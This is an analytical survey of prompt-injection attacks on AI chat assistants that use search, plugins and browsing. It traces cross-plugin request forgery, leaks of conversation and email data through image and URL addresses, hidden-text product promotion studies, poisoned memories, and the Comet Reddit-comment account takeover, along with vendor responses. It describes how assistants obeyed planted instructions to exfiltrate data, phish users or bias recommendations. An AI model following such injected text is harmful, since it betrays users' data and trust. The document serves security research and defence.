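OpenAI did not mention injected instructions either when it discussed browsing safety. It had limited its browser to GET requests, which fetch pages, so that the browser could not submit forms. OpenAI acknowledged that this reduced some risks but did not eliminate them. It also relied on Microsoft's existing work to keep unreliable or problematic pages out of Bing's results. Such filtering may remove a bad website, but it would probably not remove an academic profile that contains one line of white text.

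Willison was already worried in April about the "exploding variety of combinations" of plugins. He imagined a user with an email plugin and a database-querying plugin that Willison had built. An email might contain instructions that made ChatGPT run a query and put the results in a link. He showed that ChatGPT would produce such a link, but he tested only part of the attack because he typed the request himself. He also noted that OpenAI's browsing mode ran separately from other plugins, and guessed that the company wanted to prevent such interactions.

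### From one plugin to another

OpenAI began releasing web browsing and plugins to the public on 12 May 2023, according to *Testing a Red Team's Claim of a Successful "Injection Attack" of ChatGPT-4* (Losey, 2023). Within days, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had injected instructions into a chat through a plugin that read YouTube transcripts. *ChatGPT Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts* (Tom's Hardware) explains that he added text to the end of the transcript of one of his own videos. When he asked ChatGPT to summarise the video, it told a joke and called itself a genie, as he had instructed in the added text.

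Rehberger then turned to WebPilot, a plugin that read web pages. OpenAI had kept its own browser apart from other plugins, but a user could enable WebPilot alongside them. In *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, a post on his blog Embrace the Red, he describes a page whose text made ChatGPT search for flights with the Expedia plugin, although the user had only asked it to read the page.

Text returned by one plugin could trigger another because the plugins shared a context. After WebPilot returned a page, the model chose its next action based on the page's text, the user's question, and the documentation for every enabled plugin. If the page contained a request for flights, ChatGPT called Expedia as the suitable tool without checking that the request had come from the user.

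Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More* reports an independent reproduction. Its writer copied an article, added a request for flights from Seattle to Hawaii at the end, and asked ChatGPT to summarise it. ChatGPT summarised the article correctly, told the writer he had mentioned wanting such a flight, and used Expedia to find three, but did not book any. ChatGPT mistook text in the article for a request from its user, which looks very much like the role confusion Ye and colleagues later studied.

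Zapier's plugin could do more harm than a flight search because it could read a user's email once the user had authorised it. In Rehberger's most serious demonstration, ChatGPT read a planted page through WebPilot, retrieved the user's latest email through Zapier, summarised it, and sent the summary out by having WebPilot open a URL that contained it. In *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, Willison called this the first working proof of concept he had seen that used ChatGPT plugins to steal private data.

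OpenAI's limit on its own browser would not have prevented this last step, which needed only a request to fetch a page. On Embrace the Red, Rehberger named the attack "cross plugin request forgery", after an older attack in which a web page causes a visitor's browser to send unwanted requests to other sites. He also described ChatGPT as a confused deputy. He wrote the instructions to work from within a longer page, so someone who controlled only part of a page could use them.

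Zapier responded by requiring the user to confirm such actions. The confirmation had to be tied to the authenticated user, because otherwise a planted page could include an instruction for ChatGPT to follow the confirmation link itself.

### Leaks through images, and an accident

Even without access to a mailbox, a planted page could extract parts of the conversation. ChatGPT automatically loaded images that appeared in its answers, and an image's address can carry text to whoever runs the server. In another post, also titled *ChatGPT Plugins*, Rehberger demonstrated a page that used this to send out earlier parts of a chat. He had reported the image problem to OpenAI on 9 April 2023, before the public release of plugins, and OpenAI told him that the behavior was a feature and that no changes were planned. Roman Samoilenko had found the same weakness independently in late March.

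Tom's Hardware had less success with a version of this attack that Samoilenko had made for pasted text. ChatGPT refused, both with plugins and with browsing, and called the image unsafe. The text and the way it arrived differed from Rehberger's demonstration, so the refusal does not contradict his result or show that OpenAI had closed the leak. In an informal estimate not based on measurements, the writer said ChatGPT might follow injected instructions half the time or less, and added that even a hypothetical 10% success rate would be useful to a criminal who could reach many people.

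OpenAI added guidance about user confirmation to its plugin rules, but Embrace the Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* soon reported that new plugins with similar flaws were still appearing in the plugin store. One of them, Chat with Code, could act on a user's account at the code-hosting site GitHub. A Reddit user then described a conversation in which ChatGPT unexpectedly posted an issue to GitHub while both Chat with Code and a page-reading plugin were enabled.

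This appears to have been an accident with no attacker involved. Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* reports that OpenAI withdrew the plugin within hours of the case reaching the front page of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Removing the plugin did not fix the general problem. In a later post, Embrace the Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*, Rehberger wrote that calling plugins without the user's confirmation now broke the store's rules, but that OpenAI enforced them inconsistently.

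### From plugins to built-in search

OpenAI eventually withdrew plugins. According to SC Media's *ChatGPT 0click plugin exploit risked leak of private GitHub repos*, they became "Actions", which are available through customised versions of ChatGPT. Web search became part of ChatGPT itself.

This ended the attacks that ran from WebPilot to Expedia or Zapier. One company now also controlled both the search tool and the model that read the results. With WebPilot, a third party fetched the page and OpenAI received whatever text came back. A company that runs its own search can filter pages before the model reads them, restrict which addresses the model opens, and train the model on the kind of text its own tools return.

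Built-in search also changed which users were likely to encounter a planted page. With plugins, users had to select one that could read web pages, and in the demonstrations the user directed ChatGPT to the attacker's page. Once the model could search without being told to, an ordinary question could bring in a planted page that ranked high enough.

Built-in search alone lets a chatbot do less than WebPilot and Zapier did together, but Willison's concern about combining tools still applies whenever tools share a context, whether they come from outside developers or the chatbot's maker.

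Text from the page still entered the same context as the user's question. According to Wikipedia's *Prompt injection*, *The Guardian* reported in December 2024 that hidden text on web pages could affect ChatGPT's search tool. Almost two years after Riedl wrote his line of white text for Bing, the same basic technique worked on another company's search product.

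## Experiments that changed what live search products recommend

Greshake and colleagues used hidden text to get Bing Chat to recommend Fujifilm cameras in 2023, but did not show what it recommended without that text. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) counted recommendations with and without planted text on two public search tools, Microsoft's Bing Copilot (the renamed Bing Chat) and Perplexity. They studied preference manipulation, the practice of writing a web page or plugin description so that a model chooses the author's product or source over others.

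### Invented cameras against Nikon and Fujifilm

Researchers at ETH Zurich put 50 dummy pages on a single domain owned by their lab. The pages advertised cameras, books and news outlets that did not exist. Some also contained an injection, which could be hidden in tiny white type. A typical injection told the model that the advertised camera was the best, and instructed it to mention no other camera and to keep the message from the user.

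Bing's answers often began by listing every product it had found, so counting mentions would have exaggerated the effect. The researchers instead looked for a phrase explicitly recommending a particular product, and used citations if there was no such phrase.

In one test, Bing chose only among invented cameras. Without an injection, it always recommended both of two comparable cameras, A and B. With an injection on A's page, it was 2.5 times as likely to recommend A as B. Bing already recommended A every time, so the injection could only have produced this gap by making it recommend B less often, about 40% of the time if A stayed at 100%.

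The researchers then asked Bing to choose between invented cameras and real ones from established brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Bing recommended the real cameras 57.9% of the time and the invented ones 34.0% of the time, a difference the researchers attributed to brand recognition. With an injection of a few hidden lines, Bing recommended an invented camera 59.4% of the time, about as often as it had recommended the real cameras without an injection.

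The rise from 34.0% to 59.4% may overstate the gain. According to the paper's appendix, the figures come from runs that mixed three real cameras with invented ones, and the chart shows injected, uninjected and real cameras side by side. The 34.0% therefore seems to be for invented cameras that competed with an injected one, whose hidden text told Bing to ignore them. They might have done better without any injection in the answer.

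Nestaas and colleagues also tested plugin descriptions, using GPT-4 and Claude 3 models. They wrote functions that claimed to fetch news or flight schedules, and changed one function's description to favour it over the others. This change made a model up to 7.2 times as likely to choose a news plugin as a comparable competitor, and in some cases raised the plugin's selection rate from 0% to over 90%. The plugins ran locally and were never public, so these figures describe how the models chose between descriptions, not what happened in ChatGPT's plugin store.

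### When every seller injects

When a seller gains from an injection, competitors have a reason to copy it. Nestaas and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if everyone had held back. In the invented figures below, each cell gives the percentage of answers recommending seller A's camera, followed by the percentage recommending seller B's.

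| | B leaves its page alone | B injects |
|---|---|---|
| **A leaves its page alone** | 60, 60 | 20, 80 |
| **A injects** | 80, 20 | 40, 40 |

Injecting can raise A's rate from 60% to 80% if B leaves its page alone, and from 20% to 40% if B also injects. The same is true for B, so they both inject and get 40%, although each could have had 60% if neither had. The buyer loses too, because the advice now depends on hidden text.

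To test this on live products, the researchers asked Bing and Perplexity to recommend one of four competing listings, and varied how many contained an injection. They report that a seller always did better by attacking than by not attacking, but that all sellers lost recommendations as more of them attacked. They know of no clear equivalent in ordinary search-engine optimisation, where a site owner can promote a page but has few ways to push a competitor's down.

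The word "always" may be too strong. Claude 3 Opus, which Perplexity offered as one of its models, often refused to recommend anything when it found several injections. In the version of the paper that Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) published under the same title, the charts have a number at each step, which the caption does not explain. If each number is a seller's gain from joining the attackers, the fourth seller to inject loses 16 percentage points on Bing and 99 with Claude 3 Opus. For Claude, only one of the four numbers is positive. This would fit the refusals, since the last honest seller has little reason to inject if the model then recommends nobody.

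In the plugin tests, Claude by default chose a neutral plugin that collected news from many providers. A single attacker could override this choice, but when several plugins attacked, Claude went back to the neutral one or chose none. GPT-4 Turbo mostly ignored the neutral plugin throughout.

### Praise without an order, and orders on another page

Explicit instructions worked best on the search engines, but Nestaas and colleagues found that greeting the assistant by name and praising the product was sometimes enough. Plugins needed stronger language. Wildly exaggerated claims about a plugin or its competitors' wrongdoing made a difference, but calling it the best news source on the internet did not.

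The paper's printed examples of these attacks contain some explicit instructions, although it presents the attacks as having none. The message that greets Bing also includes a request not to tell the user about the message, and the plugin description ends with an instruction about which function the model should use. The examples are better evidence that an instruction can be phrased as an argument than that praise alone is enough.

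Injections also worked better when their wording matched the user's question. When the user asked for the best camera to buy and the injection used almost the same words, the attacker's camera was the only one mentioned in 36% of answers, compared with 0% to 9% otherwise. Search engines have long encouraged site owners to match their pages to what people search for. Nestaas and colleagues therefore find it hard to say where legitimate optimisation ends, and warn that a defence against injected instructions may not stop a page from getting its product recommended by falsely calling it the best.

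An injection can also promote something on a different page. The researchers invented several news outlets, including the *Nachmittag Post*, and planted text on another outlet's page instructing the model to report only the *Post*'s news. Bing complied in at most 25% of trials, compared with 95% to 100% when the injection was on the promoted product's own page. The attack worked best when Bing read the page containing the injection last, so ranking high in the search results did not necessarily help. Perplexity followed such injections more often than Bing did.

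In 80% of the successful attacks on Bing, the answer did not mention the page that contained the injection. A reader who checked the links would have found nothing wrong, and the *Post* could have denied involvement. Attempts to suppress a single news story succeeded about as often as direct attacks, but were easier to notice because the planted page was a story calling the targeted one a hoax.

### The searches named the test site

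The main weakness of the study is that most of the queries listed the invented products and named the lab's domain, whereas an ordinary buyer would just ask for a good camera. The dummy pages ranked too low to appear for that question. In effect, the study measured whether chatbots followed injected instructions on pages they were directed to, not how often they would find such pages on their own. Nestaas and colleagues accepted this limitation because it kept fake cameras out of strangers' search results and let them change one page at a time.

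The pages were also unusually short. Until 11 April 2024, Bing gave the model no more than about 400 characters from each page, and the researchers wrote theirs to fit. An injection could take up most of such a page, but would be a small part of a full-length camera review. After that date, Bing treated the pages as a different type of search result, with room for thousands of characters, and the researchers' code no longer reproduced their findings.

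In one experiment, the researchers did not direct the search to a planted page. They added a footnote to their lab's GitHub page claiming that the page was the only reliable source about the lab and that the lab's main website should not be trusted. Both pages already ranked in the top five results for a search on the lab. The researchers then asked for information about the lab ten times with each of three models in Perplexity: its default model, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o. Each model read the GitHub page in seven or eight of its ten trials and repeated the planted sentence every time it did. Bing paraphrased the sentence in all five of its trials.

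These samples are too small to measure compliance rates precisely. A model that complied 69% of the time would still comply in all eight trials about 5% of the time. Few other pages competed with this one on a question about the lab, just as few competed with Riedl's profile on questions about him.

Nestaas and colleagues asked Bing Copilot about people, films, recipes and other popular topics from 2023, then used Bing's search API to check how the pages it read ranked. In half the searches, at least one page ranked below tenth place, so a planted page might reach the model without appearing on the first page of results, although these searches were not about shopping.

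The researchers reported their findings to the companies in March 2024, and according to the 2025 version of the paper, Microsoft changed Bing to mitigate the attacks. The Bing percentages describe Bing as it was in early 2024.

### Real product pages in a new order

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues reported similar attacks on pages for real products in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (2024), which appeared in the same month as the ETH paper. They collected manufacturers' pages for eight brands in each of 50 categories, such as tablets. A model received a category's eight pages in random order and had to recommend the products, with a paragraph for each. The product it mentioned first scored 8, the next 7, and so on, with 0 for any it left out.

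In each category, the researchers tried to promote the product with the lowest average score. They had a second language model write several injections, tested each on the recommending model, kept the best, and asked for improvements. A Chuwi tablet that usually finished in the bottom half consistently came first with the injection.

The researchers compared each product's gain with the most it could have gained:

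share of possible gain = (score after − score before) / (8 − score before)

For example, a product whose average score rose from 2 to 7 would gain 5 of a possible 6 points, or 83%. The averages across the categories were as follows.

| Model | Mean gain in score | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6.02 | 95.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.00 | 82.9% |
| Mixtral 8x22 | 4.13 | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.38 | 57.5% |
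| Perplexity's Sonar Large Online | 2.89 | 54.2% |

When the researchers swapped products and page texts in tests without injections, GPT-4 Turbo ranked products largely by name, and the page text had little effect. An injection on a page still moved a product up five places. GPT-4 Turbo was also easier to manipulate than GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and less capable model.

Pfrommer and colleagues assembled the prompt for the first four models themselves. Only the test on Sonar, a Perplexity model, used a commercial system that could read the web. They chose Sonar because they could not run automated tests on Perplexity's full search tool, and they gave it links to altered copies of the pages. They repeated each injection 15 times in a page, in case the software passed only part of the text to the model. The injections produced a gain of almost three places, even though the researchers had developed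 them against GPT-4 Turbo and did not adapt them to Sonar.

Because the researchers supplied the links, the Sonar test is closer to a user pasting a link than to an ordinary search. They saw similar behaviour in the full Perplexity product, but describe that evidence as anecdotal. The task called for all eight products, so the scores measure how far an injection changed their order, but not whether it could get a poor product into an answer that would otherwise have left it out. The ETH tests give better evidence on that, although they used invented products.

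### The Guardian's test of ChatGPT search

*The Guardian* tested ChatGPT search in late 2024, when it was still limited to paying customers. According to heise's *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search*, ChatGPT answered questions in the test about a camera rated on a website made to look like a page of product reviews. When the page contained a hidden request for a purely positive assessment, ChatGPT gave one despite the page's negative ratings. It also used hidden content when summarising pages.

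The test covered more than shopping advice. The Star's *ChatGPT search is vulnerable, can easily mislead users* (2025) mentions a security researcher who reportedly found that ChatGPT could return malicious code from websites. OpenAI did not comment on the specific case, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT search found vulnerable to manipulation*. Another security researcher, Jacob Larsen, told *The Guardian* there was a high risk that people would build websites purely to manipulate chatbots, though he believed OpenAI could partly solve the problem.

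Digital Watch was wrong to call this the first proof of such manipulation on a live AI search tool. Nestaas and colleagues had published their results on Bing and Perplexity six months earlier, and Riedl had influenced Bing in 2023.

A handful of trials is enough to show that an attack is possible. Chance is an unlikely explanation for a glowing answer, because a fair summary of a page full of negative reviews would not be entirely positive. But a few trials with one fake camera cannot show how often ChatGPT would comply, and heise gives no success rate. The test also provides little evidence of how often users would encounter such an attack, since ChatGPT was answering questions about particular pages and did not have to pick the fake one from thousands of camera reviews. OpenAI has since replaced the models behind ChatGPT, so the result does not show how the current product behaves.

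### Twelve assistants and a server log

Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* describes a June 2026 test of a similar page on newer chatbots. The page was a fake review of nonexistent wireless earbuds, with off-screen text instructing AI assistants to call the earbuds the best available and add a verification tag to the answer. The testers pasted a link to the page into each of twelve consumer chatbots and asked whether there was anything they should know before buying.

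The testers gave each chatbot its own copy of the page, with a different tag in the hidden text and an address that nobody could guess. The server log showed whether each chatbot had fetched its copy, and a tag in an answer could only have come from the hidden text.

Nine chatbots fetched the page, and only Mistral followed the hidden instruction. It summarised the review sensibly, including the complaints about the battery, then added the planted praise and the tag. Claude, Grok and Kimi warned the user about the instruction. Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and ERNIE answered from the page without following it. Perplexity said it could not retrieve the page, but the log showed a fetch in both of its runs, and its suggested follow-up questions contained details from the review.

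One of the twelve chatbots complied with the hidden text, but three never opened the page and should not count toward the success rate. The other nine fetched the page, but this shows only that the file reached the company's servers. Software may have removed the hidden paragraph before the model saw it. Only Mistral, Claude, Grok and Kimi gave answers showing that the hidden text had reached the model, and one of those four complied. The rate of compliance after exposure could therefore be anywhere from one in nine to one in four, even before allowing for chance.

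Every chatbot except Perplexity was run only once, so chance could have strongly affected the results. A chatbot that obeyed the injected instruction one time in five would pass a single trial 80% of the time. The testers deliberately made the instruction obvious, which makes Mistral's failure more striking but tells us little about how the others would handle a subtler one. The test is enough to establish that Mistral obeyed and that three others noticed the attack, but not to rank the products.

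Three of the chatbots, including ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, never fetched the page. ChatGPT's answer disclosed this, while Copilot's recommended a real product with a similar name. The test therefore does not show whether the successors to the products in the 2024 experiments would still follow a hidden instruction.

The testers had also claimed in the visible text, without support, that the battery stopped holding its charge after about three months. Four of the eight chatbots that answered from the page repeated this as fact, and the other four warned that it was unverified. The false claim was more effective than the hidden instruction, and larger experiments in 2026 found the same pattern.

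### Newer models resist commands better than false evidence

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model would recommend an attacker's chosen product or service. They ran 13 models in their own search program on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. The program returned real results but replaced one or more of the top three with planted ones. The researchers tried six kinds of manipulation on each question and also ran it with clean results.

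Hidden instructions succeeded in two of 572 attempts (0.3%), once with Gemini 3 Flash and once with Gemini 3.5 Flash. False evidence hidden in the same parts of the page succeeded 2.4% of the time. A single page made to look like it came from an authoritative institution succeeded 14.2% of the time, and several apparently independent sources that agreed with one another succeeded 24.8% of the time. The most effective method, at 37.2%, used a fake authority, a review that cited it, and a forum post that cited both.

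The rates behind these averages varied widely by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the attacker's choice, GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in 0.8% of cases, and Gemini 3 Flash recommended it in 31.4%. When the attack used apparently independent sources, it succeeded against Gemini 3 Flash 72.7% of the time.

The rate for hidden instructions is far below the 95% to 100% that Nestaas and colleagues recorded for direct attacks on Bing in 2024. Chen and colleagues used different questions and ran the models outside any consumer product, but the gap is large enough to suggest that models have become much better at ignoring commands on web pages. It would also fit the view of Ye and colleagues that defences mostly recognise familiar attacks, since hidden notes to AI assistants are now very familiar, while a fake review that cites a fake institute looks like ordinary evidence.

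The attackers in that study did not revise their pages after seeing a model's answer. *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (Caville, Kayser and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who could. The researchers saved the pages that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 found when asked for a ranked list, such as the best restaurants in a city. A separate model then edited one page to promote a real business already mentioned on it. After each edit, the researchers gave Claude the whole set of pages again, in the same order, and told the attacking model where the business now ranked. The attacking model had up to 20 attempts with each technique.

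The business reached first place in 62 of 124 such trials. A lucky answer could have ended a trial early, so the researchers retested the successful edits in fresh sessions, and the edits worked 80.5% of the time on average. Plain statements that the business ranked first, and ready-made lists with it at the top, generally worked better than instructions to the model, though the size of the difference varied by Claude model.

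Both studies included Claude Haiku 4.5. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, it resisted every hidden instruction but still recommended the attacker's choice in 12.5% of cases overall. Caville and colleagues report a much higher rate across their two models, probably partly because their attacker could learn from its failures and because moving a real business up a list is easier than getting a model to endorse a planted recommendation about health or money. A restaurant owner could do much the same by editing the restaurant's page and asking the chatbot again. But each new version would have to get through the chatbot's live search before it could affect an answer, a step Caville and colleagues left out of their experiment.

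## Security researchers' reports on consumer search products

Security researchers who look for flaws in commercial chatbots usually attack the finished product, including the live search that Caville and colleagues left out. When an attack works, they tell the company, often wait for a fix, and then publish a vulnerability report. Such a report is evidence that the attack was possible on one product on one date, but it seldom includes a success rate.

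A recorded success can come from an attack that mostly fails. If an injected instruction works one time in ten, a researcher who tries it 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one success. People who report vulnerabilities rarely publish their failures, but Search Engine World's testers counted the other chatbots as well as the one that followed the injected instruction. In the safety bounty programme OpenAI launched in March 2026, an injection that takes over a user's agent must work at least half the time to qualify (OpenAI, 2026).

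Most of the researchers who reported these flaws also have a commercial interest. Tenable, Permiso and Cato Networks sell security products, and Brave was developing its own browsing assistant when it demonstrated an attack on Perplexity's. This interest is little reason to doubt the demonstrations, several of which the affected companies confirmed, but more reason to be wary of claims that hundreds of millions of people could be at risk.

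### A question that led ChatGPT to a planted site

Tenable's *The Trifecta* noted in September 2025 that attacks through web pages typically require some deception first, such as persuading the user to ask for a summary of a malicious site. Five weeks later, Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025) described an attack on ChatGPT that required the user only to ask a question.

The researchers built websites on obscure subjects, including a humorous site about their own team, the "LLM Ninjas". When they asked ChatGPT about the LLM Ninjas, it found the site through search and included a planted phrase in its answer. The user in this test had not opened the site or pasted a link to it.

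The site served the planted text only to OpenAI's browsing software and showed other visitors ordinary content. The researchers did this because they thought Bing would be less likely to index a site that contained only an injection. It also meant that a user who clicked through to check ChatGPT's source would have found nothing wrong.

Riedl's white text had already reached Bing through ordinary search in 2023, as had the footnote on the ETH lab's GitHub page in 2024, so Tenable overstates when it calls the attack unprecedented. Like those pages, the LLM Ninjas site had almost no competition for the question. The result shows that in late 2025 neither ChatGPT's search nor its model reliably stopped such a page, but not that a planted camera review would reach ChatGPT as easily.

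Tenable's researchers also concluded that when ChatGPT opens a page, it passes the task to a second model, SearchGPT, which has no access to the user's saved memories or conversation. The browsing model identified itself in its output as SearchGPT, but a model's description of itself is weak evidence. Better evidence came from a user account with a saved preference for emojis, because answers that came from browsing had none. If Tenable is right, a page with planted instructions should be able to distort an answer but not steal private information, because the model that reads the page has none. The researchers later found a way around this separation.

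### Comments on pages the user asked about

In Tenable's other tests, the user told ChatGPT which page to read. The researchers set up blogs with dummy content, left instructions in the comments, and asked ChatGPT for a summary. Its browsing model followed the instructions. Tenable warns that attackers could leave such comments across popular blogs and news sites, but the researchers tried this only on their own blogs. Khodayari and colleagues traced very few of the injections they found to user comments.

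A comment did much more damage in Comet, a browser from the search company Perplexity whose assistant can open pages and act on them. In August 2025, *Agentic Browser Security*, a report by Chaikin and Sahib for the browser company Brave, described a user who opened a Reddit discussion and clicked a button to summarise it. One comment contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader chooses to reveal it.

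After the user's first click, Comet's assistant followed the instructions without further input from the user. It looked up the email address on the user's Perplexity account, started a login that made Perplexity email a one-time code, and read the code in the user's Gmail. It then posted the address and the code as a reply on Reddit, where the attacker could use them to take over the Perplexity account.

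Browsers normally prevent code on one website from reading another site's pages. This protection didn't stop the attack because the assistant, not code on Reddit's page, opened Gmail, just as the user would have, in a browser that was already logged in. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, but the assistant has far more authority for an attacker to exploit than a chatbot that only searches.

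Before launching Comet, Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test the browser. The firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes four injection techniques that could extract private information from a user's Gmail.

### Links and warnings in the assistant's own answer

A chatbot without access to Gmail can still direct its user to a harmful site. Permiso's *ChatGPhish*, a May 2026 report, describes the planted links in ChatGPT summaries mentioned earlier. The researchers opened a GitHub project page in Firefox and used the browser's menu to have ChatGPT summarise it. ChatGPT described the project correctly, then added a fake notice that someone had connected a new device to the user's account, with a link to the researchers' site.

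The attack also worked from an ordinary web page on the researchers' own server, so it did not depend on GitHub. The problem was not a fault in Firefox, which only passed the page to ChatGPT. In another version, the notice contained a QR code. Scanning it moves the user to a phone, where the computer's warnings about suspicious addresses no longer apply.

Permiso argues that people will trust a warning more when it appears in ChatGPT's own format. That is plausible, since the warning follows a correct summary and nothing marks it as text from the page, but Permiso did not test whether anyone would click.

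Tenable found that ChatGPT ran most web addresses through an OpenAI safety check before displaying them and left out those it judged unsafe. But the check always approved addresses on Bing's domain, including those that Bing's search results use to redirect visitors to other sites. A link could therefore pass the check and still lead to a phishing page. Permiso does not mention the check, so it is unclear whether its links passed or never went through it.

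### Addresses that carry data out

A web page with injected instructions can also extract information from a chat without the user clicking anything. Rehberger showed this in 2023 using image URLs that contained parts of the conversation.

Remote images still loaded in Permiso's tests three years later. They revealed the user's internet address, some browser details, and when ChatGPT displayed its answer. This is less serious than the leak Rehberger had found, because Permiso did not show private parts of a conversation being sent out. A user who opens an attacker's own website reveals most of those details anyway. The images would be more useful to an attacker when the planted text was on a site run by somebody else, such as GitHub, or when the attacker wanted to know whether a particular person had asked ChatGPT about the page.

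Tenable extracted private information, but it took several steps because ChatGPT and SearchGPT were separate. The planted comment first made SearchGPT end its summary with new instructions. That summary then became part of the user's conversation with ChatGPT, where a display fault hid the instructions from the user. When the user sent another message, ChatGPT reread the conversation, followed the instructions and leaked private data piece by piece through image addresses.

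Tenable's attack goes a step beyond the role confusion that Ye and colleagues studied, in which injected text imitated a more trusted role. Here the instructions were part of the assistant's own earlier answer, so ChatGPT had no label marking them as text from a stranger's comment. Keeping the page away from private data protected the user only until the page's summary entered the conversation.

xAI's chatbot Grok leaked data more directly. According to Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026), Grok sent out a user's chat history when asked to summarise a planted page. The page carried its instructions in a form that text filters could not read but Grok could recover. Security Affairs' *Zero-Click Grok Chat History Theft* explains that Grok put the data into the address of an attacker's website and opened that address, supposedly to fetch more context. Anthropic's restriction on its fetch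 tool is meant to prevent this kind of leak.

Adversa AI and Tenable both call their attacks "zero-click", but they use the term differently. In Tenable's attack, the user asked ChatGPT a question and ChatGPT found the planted site. In Adversa AI's attack, the user asked Grok to summarise a particular page, so the attack reaches only people who ask about that page, and an attacker would still have to bring them to it. Neither attack required the user to click anything further.

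### Instructions saved to memory

An instruction saved to a chatbot's memory can remain there after the web page it came from is gone. ChatGPT automatically adds the facts and preferences it has saved about a user to later conversations, whereas users of the mock application that Greshake and colleagues built had to ask for the old notes.

Rehberger found that he could plant false memories in ChatGPT through untrusted content. A reader of Schneier's security blog post *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* quoted a press account in which ChatGPT recorded that a user was 102 years old and lived in the Matrix.

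Tenable combined ChatGPT's memory with the leak through web addresses. SearchGPT's answer led ChatGPT to save a supposed preference about how the user wanted responses written, which made every later answer send out private information. ChatGPT displayed its usual notice of a memory update, so an attentive user could have noticed the change. Tenable presents this attack only on GPT-4o, the older model it used for most of its research, but it repeated its other three complete attacks on ChatGPT 5.

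A preference saved by an assistant can bias its later advice even if no data is stolen. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes real attempts to plant lasting recommendations through links that open an assistant with a prompt already filled in. When a visitor clicks what looks like a button for an AI summary, the prompt also asks the assistant to remember the site as a trusted source. Microsoft counted more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries over 60 days, and Reflectiz's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* repeats these figures.

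The text arrives through the link as if the user had typed it, so this is not retrieval injection. But the aim is the preference manipulation that Nestaas and colleagues studied, and here ordinary businesses were attempting it for themselves. If an assistant saved a note that one camera shop was especially reliable, the note might affect its answer to a question about tripods months later.

Microsoft counted attempts, not all of which will have worked. The Decoder's *Some summarize with AI buttons are secretly injecting ads* reports that success varied by platform and changed as companies improved their defences.

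### What counts as a vulnerability

Companies do not always agree that a demonstration has exposed a security flaw. In November, Cato Networks (2025) published an attack called HashJack, which puts instructions in a link's address. The page can be genuine and belong to a well-known site, but the browser's assistant receives the instructions along with the page's address.

Cato reported HashJack to Microsoft, Perplexity and Google. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Microsoft fixed it in late October, and Perplexity rated it critical and fixed it in November. An engineer on Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, reproduced the attack within two days, but Google classed it as low severity and closed Cato's second report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)".

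The ratings may differ partly because the assistants can do different things. Help Net Security's *New “HashJack” attack can hijack AI browsers and assistants* explains that an attacker could make Comet's assistant automatically send them data from a page. In an assistant that only writes answers, the same instructions would produce bad advice or a bad link.

Google's bounty rules make a similar distinction. SecurityWeek reports that they cover attacks that leak private data, alter a victim's account or persistently manipulate the victim's AI environment, and that Google directs complaints about content to a separate form inside each product. A planted memory would probably qualify for a bounty, but a single slanted recommendation would not.

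Permiso submitted its findings to OpenAI on 29 April 2026, and OpenAI answered the next day that it could not reproduce them from the details given. Permiso sent a fuller report on 1 May, which OpenAI first marked "Not Applicable" and later marked as a duplicate of an issue somebody else had reported. The duplicate label implies that OpenAI already knew of the behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with its two earlier responses.

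Andi Ahmeti, who worked on the research at Permiso, told TechNadu that the issue was "not fundamentally a model problem" (*When Third-Party Content Appears Inside ChatGPT Responses, Trust Gets Transferred Unintentionally*). That is a good reason to treat it as a vulnerability. Nobody can promise that a model will ignore every planted sentence, but OpenAI decides whether ChatGPT displays live links or loads remote images from a page it has summarised, and it can change that without solving prompt injection. A company can reasonably refuse to treat every misleading summary as a security flaw, but a fake account notice inside its own product is harder to dismiss.

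OpenAI's safety bounty covers problems that pose a real risk but don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. For injections, however, a report must show a hijacked agent doing something harmful or leaking sensitive information. A link that harms only the people who click it might not qualify.

### What the companies fixed

The table gives the last known state of each main case.

| Product and finder | What the user did | Company's response |
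|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT search (Tenable) | Asked a question | OpenAI fixed some of Tenable's seven findings, but this attack also worked on ChatGPT 5 |
| ChatGPT browsing (Tenable) | Asked for a summary of a blog post | As above; the phishing and data leak also worked on ChatGPT 5 |
| Comet (Chaikin and Sahib) | Opened a Reddit page and clicked to summarise it | Perplexity issued fixes, which later proved incomplete |
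| Comet and Microsoft's Edge (Cato Networks) | Opened a link and used the assistant | Both companies fixed it |
| Gemini in Chrome (Cato Networks) | Opened a link and used the assistant | Google declined to fix it |
| ChatGPT summaries (Permiso) | Opened a page and asked for a summary | No fix apparent by the end of May 2026 |
| Grok (Adversa AI) | Asked for a summary of a page | Adversa AI told xAI in June 2026 and could still repeat the attack on 19 August |

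The Permiso entry relies on eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026), which inferred from Permiso's timeline that OpenAI had not fixed the flaw. OpenAI may have changed the product since. Google declined to act on HashJack, but it had already fixed all three Gemini flaws described in Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025), including one that used planted search queries.

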